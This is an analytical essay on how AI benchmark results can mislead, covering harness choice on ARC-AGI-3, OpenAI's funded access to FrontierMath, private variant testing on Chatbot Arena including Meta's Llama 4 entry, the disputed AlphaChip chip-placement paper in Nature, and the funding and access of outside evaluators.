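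In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026), one of the entrants, describes a system that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card, using a compressed version of an open model inside OpenAI's Codex software. Each agent kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many choices about design, training and computing rather than to any single component. A score like this reflects the whole system, not just the underlying model.

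The vendors' newest models did very well with their own memory features, but the Standard harness still separated them.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal gives all of these scores except Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list doesn't name the harness, but the figure must be the Provider Adapter score because the Standard score is so much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic can each advertise their own model as the best on ARC-AGI-3, depending on which column they use.

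The same list mixes the two kinds of score. ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label every result with its harness, but the list shows GPT-6.2's 100% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% in a single ARC-AGI-3 column without labels. A reader would see the benchmark's owner making the same misleading comparison that OpenAI made in September.

### Choosing a harness

The case for a common harness is that if two models play the same games through the same software, the software can't explain why one scored higher. With separate harnesses, a vendor might win because it has better software engineers, and its score would then be weak evidence of how its model would do elsewhere. ARC Prize adds that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a truly general AI should be able to manage its own notes.

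But a common harness can still favor some models. OpenAI trains its models to rely on private reasoning that stays available, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them in a condition they were not trained for. A model trained to write careful notes would be affected less. The Standard harness therefore measures note-taking as well as puzzle-solving. Note-taking is a useful ability, but few readers of a leaderboard of "reasoning" scores would guess that it matters so much. The scores are also hard to compare with human scores, because the human testers could remember their plans between moves.

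The December scores can't show which vendor the Standard harness hurts most. Gemini 4 Argon gained 48 points from the Provider Adapter and Claude Fable 5.2 gained about 16, but all three models scored near 100% with it, so those that started lowest had the most room to improve.

The case for the vendor's harness is that it shows what customers can buy. A company that builds an agent on Astra can turn on both settings, and should, because they raised the score and lowered the cost. TNW objects that OpenAI sells a model, but the 99.9% score came from an assembled system. This objection is too strict, because the settings come with the API. Artificial Analysis also accepted vendors' software when it tested coding agents in their vendors' own programs.

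Still, not every customer uses a model as its vendor recommends. OpenAI advises developers to move from its older API to the newer one that retains reasoning, which suggests that some still use the old one. A company that wants to switch freely between vendors may also write its own simple harness and could get results closer to the Standard score. A vendor can also tune its harness to a benchmark in ways that help no customer.

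Each purpose leads to its own rule:

- **To claim that one model is better than another**, a vendor should use scores from the same harness and the same tasks. The tester should first check that the harness doesn't switch off a basic feature for one vendor while leaving it on for another.
- **To claim that customers will get a certain performance**, a vendor may use its own harness if every customer can get it and nobody built it for the benchmark. The score should come from held-out tasks, with the settings and the cost printed beside it. Any rival in the comparison should have the same chance to use its own features.

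OpenAI's launch table broke the first rule by comparing scores from different harnesses. It also broke the second, because Astra had features in its test that Sol and Opus 5 did not. OpenAI could have listed 62.7% in that row and 99.9% in a separate one, leaving the other models' cells there blank until someone had tested them the same way.

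## Benchmark owners with ties to vendors

GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 36 points when ARC Prize let it use OpenAI's own memory features. A benchmark owner makes many such choices, so it matters whether the owner depends on any of the vendors it ranks. Before relying on an owner's scores, a reader should find out:

- Who paid for the questions, and did the owner disclose this before anyone advertised a score?
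- Who can see the questions and answers? A vendor that has them can train on them, or use them to compare hundreds of experimental models and keep the changes that help.
- Who may test unreleased models in private, and how many at a time?
- Who can withdraw a score, or prevent it from ever appearing?

FrontierMath drew criticism over its funding and who could see its math problems. Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on which chatbot gives better answers, was criticized for private tests and unpublished scores.

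### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians. Ars Technica reported that Epoch was keeping the problems secret so that AI companies could not train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems. Most rival models solved around 2%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

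A post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this line in January 2025. Its author complained that the contributing mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, but that many did not know OpenAI was paying. Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had all the solutions, except those for a planned held-out set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

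Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got an answer only shortly before the o3 launch. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in a comment on the LessWrong post that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. According to Epoch, the contract would have let it tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, without naming OpenAI, but it told only some of them.

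Besiroglu added that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters replied that they worried more that OpenAI could use the problems and answers to score every experimental model and see which changes improved its mathematics, without training on them. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1, in any way. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept its promise or whether McAleese's statement is true. One of the contributing mathematicians said that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody could tell whether OpenAI had kept it.

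A held-out set would provide better evidence. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing one, although Besiroglu's comment gave the impression that it already existed. Glazer said Epoch could not vouch for the 25% until it had tested the model, but he personally believed the score was legitimate.

The economist Paul Romer described the affair as "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. The Decoder was milder, and wrote that the secrecy did not necessarily make the benchmark a worse test. OpenAI could practise on the problems and its rivals could not, which makes comparisons between the companies harder to trust, even though the problems were equally hard whoever had paid for them.

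### Why o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

On April 18, 2025, Epoch reported that the version of o3 OpenAI had just released scored about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch's own test. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's result might have differed because OpenAI used a better harness, allowed the model more computing power, or tested it on different problems. FrontierMath had contained 180 problems in November 2024, and Epoch's test used 290.

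The extra problems probably can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on the older set means about 45 correct answers. If Epoch kept those problems and the same model solved them again, the model would have scored 15.5% on the larger set even if it failed every new problem.

OpenAI had also changed the model before release. ARC Prize, which had tested a preview of o3 in December on an older puzzle benchmark, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released model was different. ARC Prize added that every version on sale used less computing power than the preview. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

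OpenAI's December announcement had included two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that the model scored 32% when it could use Python, but it scored only 11% in Epoch's test. An Epoch employee said at the time that Epoch did not know what OpenAI's higher scores meant, and guessed that they came from some mixture of extreme computing power, tools and harness.

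Customers who expected the released o3 to solve a quarter of the problems got a model that solved a tenth. OpenAI most likely advertised the result of a more expensive set-up than it later sold, which would explain the gap without leaked answers. Epoch tested a different model in April, so its result neither confirmed nor refuted the December score.

### What the held-out problems show

Epoch later divided the benchmark into Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which is research mathematics. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI by then had access to all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. No other vendor had this access.

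If OpenAI's models benefited from the access, they should do worse on the held-out problems. The table combines these results with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and tier | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

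Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed no evidence of overfitting, and that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. This is reassuring, but only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 are held out, so a gap of less than about 15 points would look like chance. OpenAI could also read those 53 questions and, in principle, have its own mathematicians solve them.

In Tier 4, both models did much better on the held-out problems. These may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the problems OpenAI had access to. A comparison with Claude, whose makers had access to neither group, would help. If Claude showed the same gap, OpenAI's access probably made no difference.

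### FrontierMath since 2025

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly without being asked. It now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and still has exclusive access to part of it.

In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch released a second version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Scores from before June 12, including both of o3's, come from the uncorrected version.

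Errors in the old answer key can also help detect leaked answers. A model that repeatedly gave the same wrong answers as the key may well have seen it.

FrontierMath is close to the end of its useful life. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. If that score covers all 41 private problems in the tier, Astra missed only one, so it must have solved nearly all the held-out problems. In that case, OpenAI's access can have added very little to the score.

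Epoch's newer test avoids the question of who has the answers, because nobody had them when Epoch chose the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other AI systems solved none. Epoch has also started to audit other organisations' benchmarks in a project called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

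### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, and its owner is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) compares the resulting leaderboard to chess rankings and warns that people now use it to judge billions of dollars of investment.

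Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%. Arena's software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. A win over a strong model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be ranked even if they have never met.

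Anonymity stops visitors from voting for a famous name, but a vendor can still enter a model that it built to please voters.

### The Llama 4 entry

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put the model second on the leaderboard. The rating was for what Meta's launch post called an "experimental chat version". Developers could not download that version, and the downloadable one ranked 32nd, according to Skila AI's *Meta's Llama 4 Topped Every Benchmark* (2026).

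Arena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to voters. It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so people could judge the answers themselves, added the released version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

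Yann LeCun later confirmed part of the criticism. As he was leaving Meta, he told the Financial Times that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun had not led the Llama 4 team and was about to start his own company, but his account fits what outsiders had already found. It doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a vendor can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

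### Testing many variants and publishing one

The Llama 4 entry was one of many versions that Meta had tried. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 vendors. They also sampled contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. They found 27 from Meta in March alone, ten from Google and one from the startup Reka. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. They found none from academic labs. Vendors did not have to publish these models' ratings, so they could keep only the best models.

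Testing several variants and publishing only the best rating raises the published rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a vendor tests 27 identical models, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. Each model has a 2.3% chance of being rated at least 20 points too high, so the chance that this happens to at least one of the 27 is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be 20 points too high.

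| Identical variants tested | Average error in the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten variants. A 20-point advantage wins a model few extra votes, but it can move the model past several others when leaderboard scores are close.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. These got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

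Arena objected that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a vendor exploits this noise when it publishes only the higher rating. The margins were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to the standard error of 10 in the example above.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of testing more variants, and here Arena's criticism is stronger. The paper's summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20. The two figures can't both be right, since testing more variants should raise the best score. Arena pointed out that the gain depends on how widely the simulated ratings vary, and that the researchers had chosen this spread themselves. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

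Arena also argued that the bias disappears as visitors cast new votes. It does shrink, but if half of a model's votes date from before the vendor selected it, about half the error remains. The vendor also advertises the rating on launch day, when few of the votes are new. Arena could remove the bias at once by discarding the votes that the vendor used to choose the model.

Arena also argues that private testing helps vendors find their best model, which is good for everyone. This holds if the variants really differ and the vendor releases the winner, but Meta released a different model.

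### Who got access to Arena

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of an "unstated policy" that favoured a few large vendors. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any vendor could test as many variants as Arena had room for. It also promised to say explicitly that all vendors may test several variants. This suggests that the old rules had left the option unclear, and a small lab that did not know about it could not use it.

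The critics had an interest too, since several of them work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticised. They disclose in the paper that they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

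Vendors also receive visitors' questions when their models take part, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena disputed the paper's separate figure of less than 9% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other downloadable models brings it to 38.6%.

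The researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The researchers note that ArenaHard scores track Arena's closely. The experiment shows that training on Arena's questions can greatly improve results on a test that resembles Arena, but not how many rating points any vendor gained this way.

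The researchers asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit each vendor to a stated number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena agreed to less than this, saying it would mark a new model's rating as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the vendor had tested more than ten models in parallel. A vendor that tests exactly ten avoids the label, although its best rating would be about 15 points too high in the example above. Arena also said it would mark retired models clearly. The researchers had counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing, while its official list had only 47.

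### Benchmarks that vendors help make

Baack and colleagues found that vendors helped write 36 of the benchmarks they highlighted in 2025. A tie can also arise after a benchmark is finished. Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, built Humanity's Last Exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and published it in January 2025. That summer, Meta bought a large stake in Scale and hired Alexandr Wang, who ran the company, as its AI chief.

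If Meta advertises a score on Humanity's Last Exam, it should therefore mention the connection. But the exam came out months before Wang joined Meta, so Scale can hardly have designed it to favour Meta. Nor is his move evidence that Meta saw any hidden questions. The tie matters more for tests that Scale still controls. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses Scale as its example of an evaluator that writes its own private questions, so outsiders cannot check whether the questions suit some models better than others.

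Vendors have good reasons to write benchmarks. Their engineers know which abilities their models lack, and few universities can afford to pay hundreds of experts for new questions. A vendor's benchmark doesn't always favour the vendor. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from an academic benchmark, yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got the top score, and OpenAI itself published the test's faults. Rivals could take that test and inspect its questions without OpenAI's permission. They could also take FrontierMath, but they couldn't see the questions that OpenAI had.

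## Google's chip-design paper and the problem of withheld code and data

Since 2020, Google has used an AI system, now called AlphaChip, to arrange parts of its own chips. Engineers still disagree about whether it does this better than a technique from the 1980s. Google's researchers made their claim in the journal *Nature*, so there was no benchmark owner to rule on it and the journal's editors had to judge it. Most of the evidence came from confidential Google designs, and the paper appeared without its code.

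### How software places blocks on a chip

A chip contains *macros*, which are large rectangular blocks such as memory arrays, and many smaller *standard cells*. Engineers position the macros so that none overlap and the cells fit well around them. They want short wires, because long ones use more power and slow down signals.

Nobody knows the exact wire lengths until another program has routed the wires, so placement software uses an estimate. For each set of connected points, it finds the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds the width to the height:

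(max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*).

Three points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6) therefore count as 3 + 5 = 8 units of wire. Google's system minimises a *proxy cost*, which combines this wirelength with density (how tightly the parts are packed) and congestion (how crowded the wiring is). The proxy cost leaves out timing. Engineers learn whether signals arrive on time, and how much power the chip uses, only after a commercial program has finished the layout.

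*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) described a method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program places the macros on a grid one at a time. Once all are placed, it receives a score based on the proxy cost and adjusts its strategy. It can also train on other designs first, which is called *pre-training*. The paper claimed that in under six hours the method produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers on all key measures.

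In the paper, Google also claimed that its method beat two existing ones. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, moves and swaps parts of the chip at random and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. RePlAce, a program from the University of California, San Diego, treats the parts as electric charges that push each other apart. The main results covered five blocks of Google's TPU.

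### The internal critique and the lawsuit

Some Google staff doubted the results before *Nature* published them. Satrajit Chatterjee managed a team that evaluated the method for commercial use. In *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, Chatterjee (2023) alleges that his team found in 2020 that commercial programs were competitive with it. He says the researchers customised their method for each design but left the rival programs on default settings. More than a third of the runs with one program, from Cadence, failed to finish, and he says the researchers counted these as wins for Google. He also quotes an email in which his supervisor told the researchers that the method was "not yet a universal win across blocks".

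Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, describe a blind test from May 2020 with very different results. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Chatterjee and Goldie's team may be describing different tests. Outsiders can't check, because the data are internal and the programs' licences forbid public comparisons.

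Chatterjee and others then wrote a paper known as "Stronger Baselines", which reported that a better version of simulated annealing usually beat Google's method. In February 2022, a Google committee refused to let them publish it, on the grounds that the experiments didn't support the conclusions. Google had an obvious interest in that decision, but the committee also had a technical reason, because the *Nature* authors had given it short scripts that produced much better results for Google's method than the critics had reported.

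Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively rejected Google's request to dismiss his whistleblower and wrongful-termination claims, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The ruling did not decide whether the paper was accurate. Google's investigator stated under oath that Chatterjee had suspected fraud but had said he had no evidence of it. News outlets do not appear to have reported how the case ended. Even a verdict might not have settled the technical dispute, because Chatterjee's claim depends on whether he had reasonable cause to believe Google was breaking the law, and he could have had reasonable cause even if he was wrong about the chips.

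### The San Diego tests and "The False Dawn"

Google released code for the method in January 2022, seven months after the paper, under the name Circuit Training. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at UC San Diego tried to reproduce the work. Google had supplied two important functions only as binaries, which outsiders can run but not read, so the team worked out what the functions did and rewrote them. The team tested three public designs, each in two manufacturing technologies, and a set of older public circuits. Simulated annealing and Cadence's program both outperformed Google's code.

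The team also found a step that the *Nature* paper had not described. Before placing the macros, Google's software grouped the standard cells using locations from a commercial program. Removing these locations made the wires up to 10% longer in the San Diego tests. Goldie and colleagues reply that the step is unimportant, reporting a wirelength of 5,133 without it and 5,176 with it on one TPU block. When the San Diego team later repeated its own test with newer code and longer training, it also found no benefit from the step. Leaving the step out of the paper made the work harder to reproduce, but the step probably does not explain the results.

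Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, then compared the San Diego study with "Stronger Baselines". In *The False Dawn* (2023), he concluded that Google's method lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He published a later version in a computing magazine as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He ran no new experiments but raised good objections to the original ones. For example, the six hours did not include pre-training, and Google reported on five blocks when it had many more. The main measure of late signals is also very noisy. In one San Diego test its standard deviation was more than half its average, so an improvement on five blocks could easily be luck.

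Markov went further and accused Google's researchers of cherry-picking and misreporting. His evidence for this is much weaker, since it shows that they left out data but not that the missing data contradicted their claims.

Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing design software, and that he had co-written "Stronger Baselines" without disclosing it. His employer is a reason to check his arguments, but it does not change anyone's measurements. His undisclosed authorship matters more. He treated the agreement between the two studies as strong evidence because separate groups had done them, and readers could not tell that he belonged to one.

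### The authors' reply

Goldie and colleagues' main reply is that the San Diego team never tested the published method. The team repeated the study in a paper that a journal accepted in December 2025, and the last column of the table below shows what it changed.

| Objection | San Diego, 2023 | *Nature* paper | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | 48 hours on 20 blocks | Google's own pre-trained model |
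| Too few programs collecting experience | 26 | 512 | 256 |
| Too few graphics chips | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Training stopped early | 160,000–350,000 steps in four tests | Trained to convergence, by the authors' account | Twice the number of rounds Google suggested |
| Outdated test chips | 45 and 12 nanometres | Below 7 nanometres, by the authors' account | 7-nanometre designs added |

The missing pre-training was a serious gap, because Google's researchers had presented the ability to learn from earlier designs as the method's main advantage. On Ariane, a public processor design, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. But the San Diego team had followed Google's instructions. According to the documentation, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's, and as of June 2023 Google still could not share the pre-trained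 model. Goldie and colleagues reply that the code had always allowed users to pre-train on their own designs.

The objection about computing power is weaker. Goldie and colleagues reproduce a graph from a later Google paper to show that more graphics chips improve the layouts. The graph stops at eight chips, the number the San Diego team used, and the same paper recommends a set-up with eight. More experience collectors would have made training faster, but having fewer matters less if the tester lets training run longer.

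The San Diego team had not always trained to convergence. It published training logs for four of its six main tests, and they show that two runs were still improving when they stopped and the other two had become unstable. Markov replied that Google's instructions did not ask for training to convergence, and that longer runs improved some measures and worsened others.

Goldie and colleagues explain that wires become congested at lower densities on modern chips, so the proxy cost may need different weights for chips made with older technologies. This could explain why a low proxy cost led to a poor finished chip, but it explains less convincingly why Google's method lost to simulated annealing, which was minimising the same proxy cost.

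The critics had also withheld data. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the files behind the 45-nanometre results and never received them, and the 12-nanometre designs were proprietary. The San Diego team has since admitted that nobody can exactly recreate the grouped designs from its 2023 study, because the grouping program produces different groupings each time it runs.

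### The 2025 retest

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024. One of the test designs was Google's 7-nanometre version of Ariane. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Estimated wirelength | Proxy cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 938,528 | 0.761 | 55 hours |
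| Simulated annealing | 804,228 | 0.750 | 11 hours |
| Cadence's program | 745,370 | 0.946 | About 1 minute |
| RePlAce | 952,429 | 1.219 | About 2 minutes |
| Human expert | 931,105 | 1.126 | Under 12 hours |

Simulated annealing used 14% less wire than AlphaChip, and Cadence's program used 21% less. At the study's cloud prices, the AlphaChip run would cost about $1,800 and the annealing run about $36. The team probably ran AlphaChip correctly, since they got a lower proxy cost than the 0.787 Google published for the same design. AlphaChip's layout also had a far lower proxy cost than the human expert's but used slightly more wire, so a low proxy cost does not guarantee a good layout.

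The results on other designs were more mixed. The team tested three designs in three technologies, and simulated annealing gave shorter wires in seven of the nine cases. AlphaChip did better on the total lateness of signals in five or six cases (the paper's text gives six, but its table shows five). The paper concludes that simulated annealing remains superior. The results support this well for wirelength but much less for timing.

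Goldie and colleagues could still object that the team used half as many collectors and graphics chips as the *Nature* paper, although the team's list of Goldie and colleagues' criticisms marks this one as fully answered. The main comparison also leaves out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for placing the standard cells. Excluding it was reasonable because Cheng and colleagues wanted to judge the 2021 claim, but a company deciding whether to use AlphaChip today would want to see it tested with DREAMPlace.

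Other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, have independently repeated the annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims by anyone outside the original project. Goldie and colleagues say that a second team at Google replicated the results before the code came out.

### What outsiders still cannot check

Anyone with suitable hardware and a licence for Cadence's software can now repeat most of the 2025 tests. Outsiders can also inspect the old training logs and check what Google's code release contains. Goldie and colleagues call that release "fully open-source", but it still includes binaries, and the critics say it lacks the *Nature* paper's version of simulated annealing.

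Nobody outside Google can check the paper's main results, because they depend on the TPU blocks and on layouts by Google's engineers. The same is true of the 2020 blind test and the part of "Stronger Baselines" that used TPU blocks. Google has released the pre-trained model but not the 20 blocks it learned from, so outsiders can't tell how closely those blocks resembled the five test blocks. If they were very similar, the method might do worse on an unfamiliar chip.

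Google has good reason to keep its chip designs secret, but it could have run more tests on public ones. Patrick Madden, a placement researcher, told Communications of the ACM that public benchmarks exist so that companies can compare results without revealing how they got them. Goldie and colleagues note that they did report results for Ariane and, in a later paper, for designs from a 2015 contest, and say that the available public designs are mostly outdated. Markov objects that the contest designs contain only a handful of macros each, which makes them a poor test of macro placement. Google and DeepMind did not supply benchmark results when Communications of the ACM later asked for them.

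### Why production use does not settle it

Google sent chips with AlphaChip layouts to manufacturers throughout the dispute. Goldie and colleagues count 10 of these layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the next generation, and 7 in Google's Axion processor. They argue that Google would never weaken a multibillion-dollar chip programme to support a research paper, and that the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the method. Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks that do not limit a chip's speed.

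The production record is good evidence that AlphaChip makes usable layouts, but much weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives. If engineers tried several methods on each of 100 blocks and kept the best layout each time, a method that was best on only 25 blocks would still have 25 layouts in the finished chip. Google has not said how many blocks its engineers tried AlphaChip on, or which other programs they tried. It also doesn't manufacture a second version of each chip with a rival's layout, so the finished chips provide no direct comparison.

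### *Nature* as a judge

*Nature*'s policy requires authors to make data and code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". According to Markov, the review file shows that the journal made acceptance conditional on their release, but *Nature* published the paper in June 2021 without either. MLPerf, by contrast, requires submitters to submit their code before it publishes a result. A journal has the most power before publication, when it can refuse a paper. Afterwards it can ask for more information, consult new reviewers, and correct or retract the paper, but it can't force a company to hand over chip designs.

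On September 20, 2023, 27 months after publication, *Nature* added a note to the paper to warn readers that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the journal's editors were investigating. *Nature* withdrew an accompanying commentary the next day, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported. Andrew Kahng had written the commentary before he helped to lead the San Diego tests. In it he praised the work, even though the paper claimed to beat RePlAce, software on which he was a senior author.

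The investigation ended in the authors' favour. In April 2024, according to Goldie and colleagues, a *Nature* editor told them in a private letter that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September the journal removed its warning and published an addendum by the authors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum and the pre-trained model. Markov complained that the addendum's new results came from one more confidential TPU block.

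The editors' finding is compatible with the San Diego results. The editors had to decide whether the paper needed correcting, and a paper can accurately report that a new method beat a weak version of simulated annealing even if a stronger version would have beaten the new method. Chip designers care more about the comparison with the stronger version, which the San Diego team could make only by running new experiments.

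*Nature* could have obtained much of this evidence before publication. One of its reviewers asked for results on a set of public circuits from 2004, which would not have revealed any of Google's designs. Markov reports that when the critics later ran those tests, Google's method did about 20% worse on wirelength.

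## What outside evaluators can and cannot check

*Nature*'s editors had to judge Google's chip software from documents, but an outside evaluator can run a vendor's product if the vendor sells it, releases its weights or grants special access.

For many models, an outside test is the only public evidence on safety. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese vendors released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31, only nine of which had any by launch. The vendors may have run other tests privately.

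### Who pays, and who grants access

Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and sells subscriptions, which start at $417 a month for one user. In *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, the firm promises that vendors cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing. However, it has offered vendors "AI Launch Support", a paid service that included performance figures and "independent validation" for a product launch (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm therefore has a financial interest in keeping some of the vendors it ranks as customers. The backers listed on its website include Adam D'Angelo, who has served on OpenAI's board.

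Vals AI, the other large commercial tester, raised $40 million from investors led by the venture capital firm a16z. It keeps its test questions private and says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results in their model documentation. 8VC, another investor, writes in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* that both vendors and the companies that buy from them use Vals AI's testing tools.

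Commercial testers often get a model before the public does. Artificial Analysis guards against special treatment with "mystery shopper" tests, which its founders described on the podcast Latent Space. The firm opens accounts that the vendor can't link to it, so the vendor can't serve it a better model than customers get.

Non-profits depend less on sales. Epoch AI relies largely on grants and donations, but it has also taken money from vendors, including for FrontierMath. It describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good for the world. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, also relies on donations. It doesn't accept payment from vendors for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed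 this and said that no other report on its website had required such approval.

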